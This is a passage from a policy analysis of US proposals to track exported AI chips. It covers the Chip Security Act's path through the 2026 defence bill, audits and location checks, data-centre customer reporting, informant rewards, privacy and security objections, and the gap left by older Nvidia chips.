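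Nvidia's announcement weakened the argument that a legal mandate might not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced its own requirement.

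BIS was sceptical too. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then its head, said there was "no technological silver bullet" and that someone would have to show that tracking worked before BIS tried to mandate it. While at the Pentagon, Estevez had tried to track sensitive goods in shipping containers and found it harder than people think, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*.

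BIS partly moved away from that position within a year. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, it made one type of data-centre authorisation depend on whether the operator could show that chips had not left the country, and named signal delay as a possible method. But that authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS did not enforce and has now rescinded. The main push for a mandate has since come from Congress.

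### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required security mechanisms on powerful AI chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

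- In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to include it in their version of the defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).
- On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, backed the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
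- On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).
- The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

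The package also includes two complementary chip bills, neither of which is mainly about tracking chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

The June 2026 House version of the Chip Security Act shows in detail how the law could work, though the final wording may differ. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finish them. From then on, a controlled AI chip would need a "chip security mechanism" whenever someone exported it, reexported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

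Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. It could be any of the following:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks using landmark servers
- another method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could therefore comply by requiring audits alone, although prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro fooled auditors with dummy servers. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice. Rehman was reading the version a House committee passed in March, but the June text has the same word.

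The June text also lets Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. The register would go further than Grunewald and Fist's proposal because it has no 100-item threshold and includes the user. But the Commerce Secretary could choose not to create it, and could also choose not to require that BIS be told when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is somewhere permitted.

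Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and it had found other export-control powers insufficient against competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Regular reports from data centres

A location check cannot identify who is using a chip, so regulators need information from the companies that rent chips out. The most useful system would require every large data centre to report the model, serial number and owner of each of its chips every quarter, and to name any customer using more than a certain amount of computing power.

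Suppose three unrelated operators in Malaysia, Thailand and Japan each rent 750 H100s to the Shanghai firm. Each supplies 11.9 million TPP, just below the 12 million at which BIS's remote-access rule begins, and none can see the other two contracts. If all three named the customer and its ultimate parent, BIS could add up the 2,250 chips, which come to 35.6 million TPP. This works only if the reporting threshold is well below 12 million. A threshold of one million TPP, or about 63 H100s, would catch a customer that split its work among more than 30 operators, while leaving out most small businesses.

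The Cloud Security Act, a more limited proposal that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could produce useful tips from large companies that have security teams and reputations to protect. But a small operator would have little reason to report its biggest customer, and BIS could not use occasional warnings to count chips or users.

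Operators could lie in regular reports too, by omitting a customer or naming a reseller instead. BIS could check the reports against payments, the register and electricity bills. The 2,000 H100s in Johor use about 2.5 megawatts, so if the operator reported only those chips but its servers drew 3.5 megawatts, it would have to explain the difference.

Most operators already keep lists of their machines for accounting and insurance, and the November 2026 rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, so compiling a quarterly report should be affordable. The harder problem is legal, because BIS cannot simply order a Malaysian data centre to report to Washington. It could make reporting a condition of new licences, or Malaysia could require the reports under its own law and share them. A Malaysian law would also cover data centres that stop buying American chips.

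### Rewards for informants

The people who pack the boxes or approve the orders may know things that no filing contains. An anonymous tip started Singapore's server investigation.

Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward informants. Export Compliance Daily reports that they modelled their proposal on a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. They also propose "qui tam" lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf. In 2022, these lawsuits made up about 70% of cases under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, and brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered.

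The comparison with fraud is encouraging but imperfect, because companies that defraud the government are often established businesses with money to pay a penalty, while a smuggler's shell company may have emptied its bank account. Rewards are therefore more likely to work against server makers, distributors and banks than against the people at the end of the chain. For the $1.5 million settlement over chip-making equipment in January 2026, a reward would have been $150,000 to $450,000. That might well persuade a warehouse worker to come forward, but might not persuade an executive earning a share of a much larger scheme.

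Rewards could also attract false accusations from competitors and former employees. Paying only after a successful case reduces that risk, but informants may then wait years. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to review reports quickly, because delays have made other programmes less effective. They also want strong protection against retaliation, which American law can give an employee in California much more easily than one at a freight forwarder in Kuala Lumpur.

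### Objections to wider tracking

Competitors and investors would want a full register because it would show which companies were buying chips, how many and when. Huizenga's amendment puts chip tracking under the same confidentiality rules as licence applications. That is reasonable protection against leaks to competitors, but a congressional committee could still publish the data, as one did with the Chinese licences.

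Security is a more serious concern. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. The June text is a little weaker than an explicit ban. It may not be read as *directing* the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or anything else that would hinder a chip or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity, but it does not stop the department from using its powers under other laws.

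AI Frontiers discusses the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Software that answers a landmark server is much less intrusive than the chip because it doesn't need access to a customer's data. But any software that accepts messages from outside can have bugs, and hackers could use one bug against every data centre that runs it. Testing the software independently before governments require it would help more than further assurances from either side of the debate.

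Foreign governments may object to an American agency tracking machines on their territory. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features, which Nvidia denied. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China has also criticised the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains. China's opposition is unsurprising because the checks exist largely to keep chips out of the country.

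Malaysia's view matters more. Its trade minister has asked Washington for the names of chip importers, so if BIS shared the register, Malaysia would get something it wants in return for its cooperation. Under the June text, Commerce must also be flexible where a country's privacy or data laws require a different approach.

Beyond the landmark servers, the main burden on lawful buyers would be false alarms. Suppose the checks cover 1 million chips, and each day 0.1% fail to answer because of repairs, power cuts or changed network settings. That would produce 1,000 alerts a day, almost all with innocent causes. The June text would give companies a reasonable time to fix the problem before reporting it, which would remove most of the alerts but also give smugglers a head start. The text would also let Commerce set lighter requirements for regions and companies it trusts.

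Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is a good reason to collect operator reports as well, but location checks are still useful because they can show that the chip has not been smuggled to Shenzhen.

Adding those reports strengthens the surveillance objection. A location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, but a customer list shows the US government who is renting large amounts of computing power, and officials may later want to know what for. Supporters can reply that the June text excludes chips inside the United States, and that a high reporting threshold would keep nearly all customers out of the database. Neither point would reassure a European company that competes with American ones.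 The June text also sets no limit on how long Commerce could keep its records, though one would be easy to add.

### Why older chips remain a gap

Nvidia supports the identity checks behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. That leaves out the H100, H200 and A100, which appear in many of the smuggling cases.

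Nvidia may be able to close part of this gap. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s, so that chip can prove its identity. This would be harder with the A100, because Nvidia introduced the relevant security features with the H100. Even where an update is possible, the owner has to install it, and someone with smuggled chips in Shenzhen would have little reason to do so.

The Chip Security Act would not reach many older chips either. In the June text, the duty begins only when someone exports or transfers a chip after the rules take effect, so the 2,000 H100s in Johor could stay there for years without a security mechanism. If the operator sold them to another Malaysian company, the duty would apply, which might tempt the operator to hide the sale.

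For older chips, regulators still need factory serial numbers and manual audits. Nvidia could help by making customers register their old chips before buying new ones. The problem will shrink as older chips break or become too expensive to run, but that could take years, and a few hundred H100s can still train a useful model.

### Which to add first

BIS should start with the register, because it needs a list of chips to know which ones have stopped responding to location checks and whether an operator has reported all of its machines. Location checks on new chips could follow quickly, since Nvidia has already built the software. Operator reports would add the most information about users, but they need cooperation from other governments and will probably take longest. Rewards don't depend on the other measures, so Congress could introduce them at any time.

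| Addition | Gap it closes | Who supplies the data | How someone could falsify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Resales and moves after delivery | Sellers and buyers | Splitting batches, giving a false address or not reporting | BIS staff to match reports |
| Location checks | Moves abroad between visits | Chips and landmark servers, through the operator | Extracting a chip's key; disconnecting the chip hides it | Up to $12.5 million a year for servers, plus false alarms |
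| Operator reports | Remote users, including those spread over several sites | Data centres and cloud companies | Omitting a customer or naming a reseller | Checking customers and compiling reports |
| Informant rewards | Schemes with convincing paperwork | Employees and business partners | Making false accusations | 10% to 30% of penalties, plus investigators' time |
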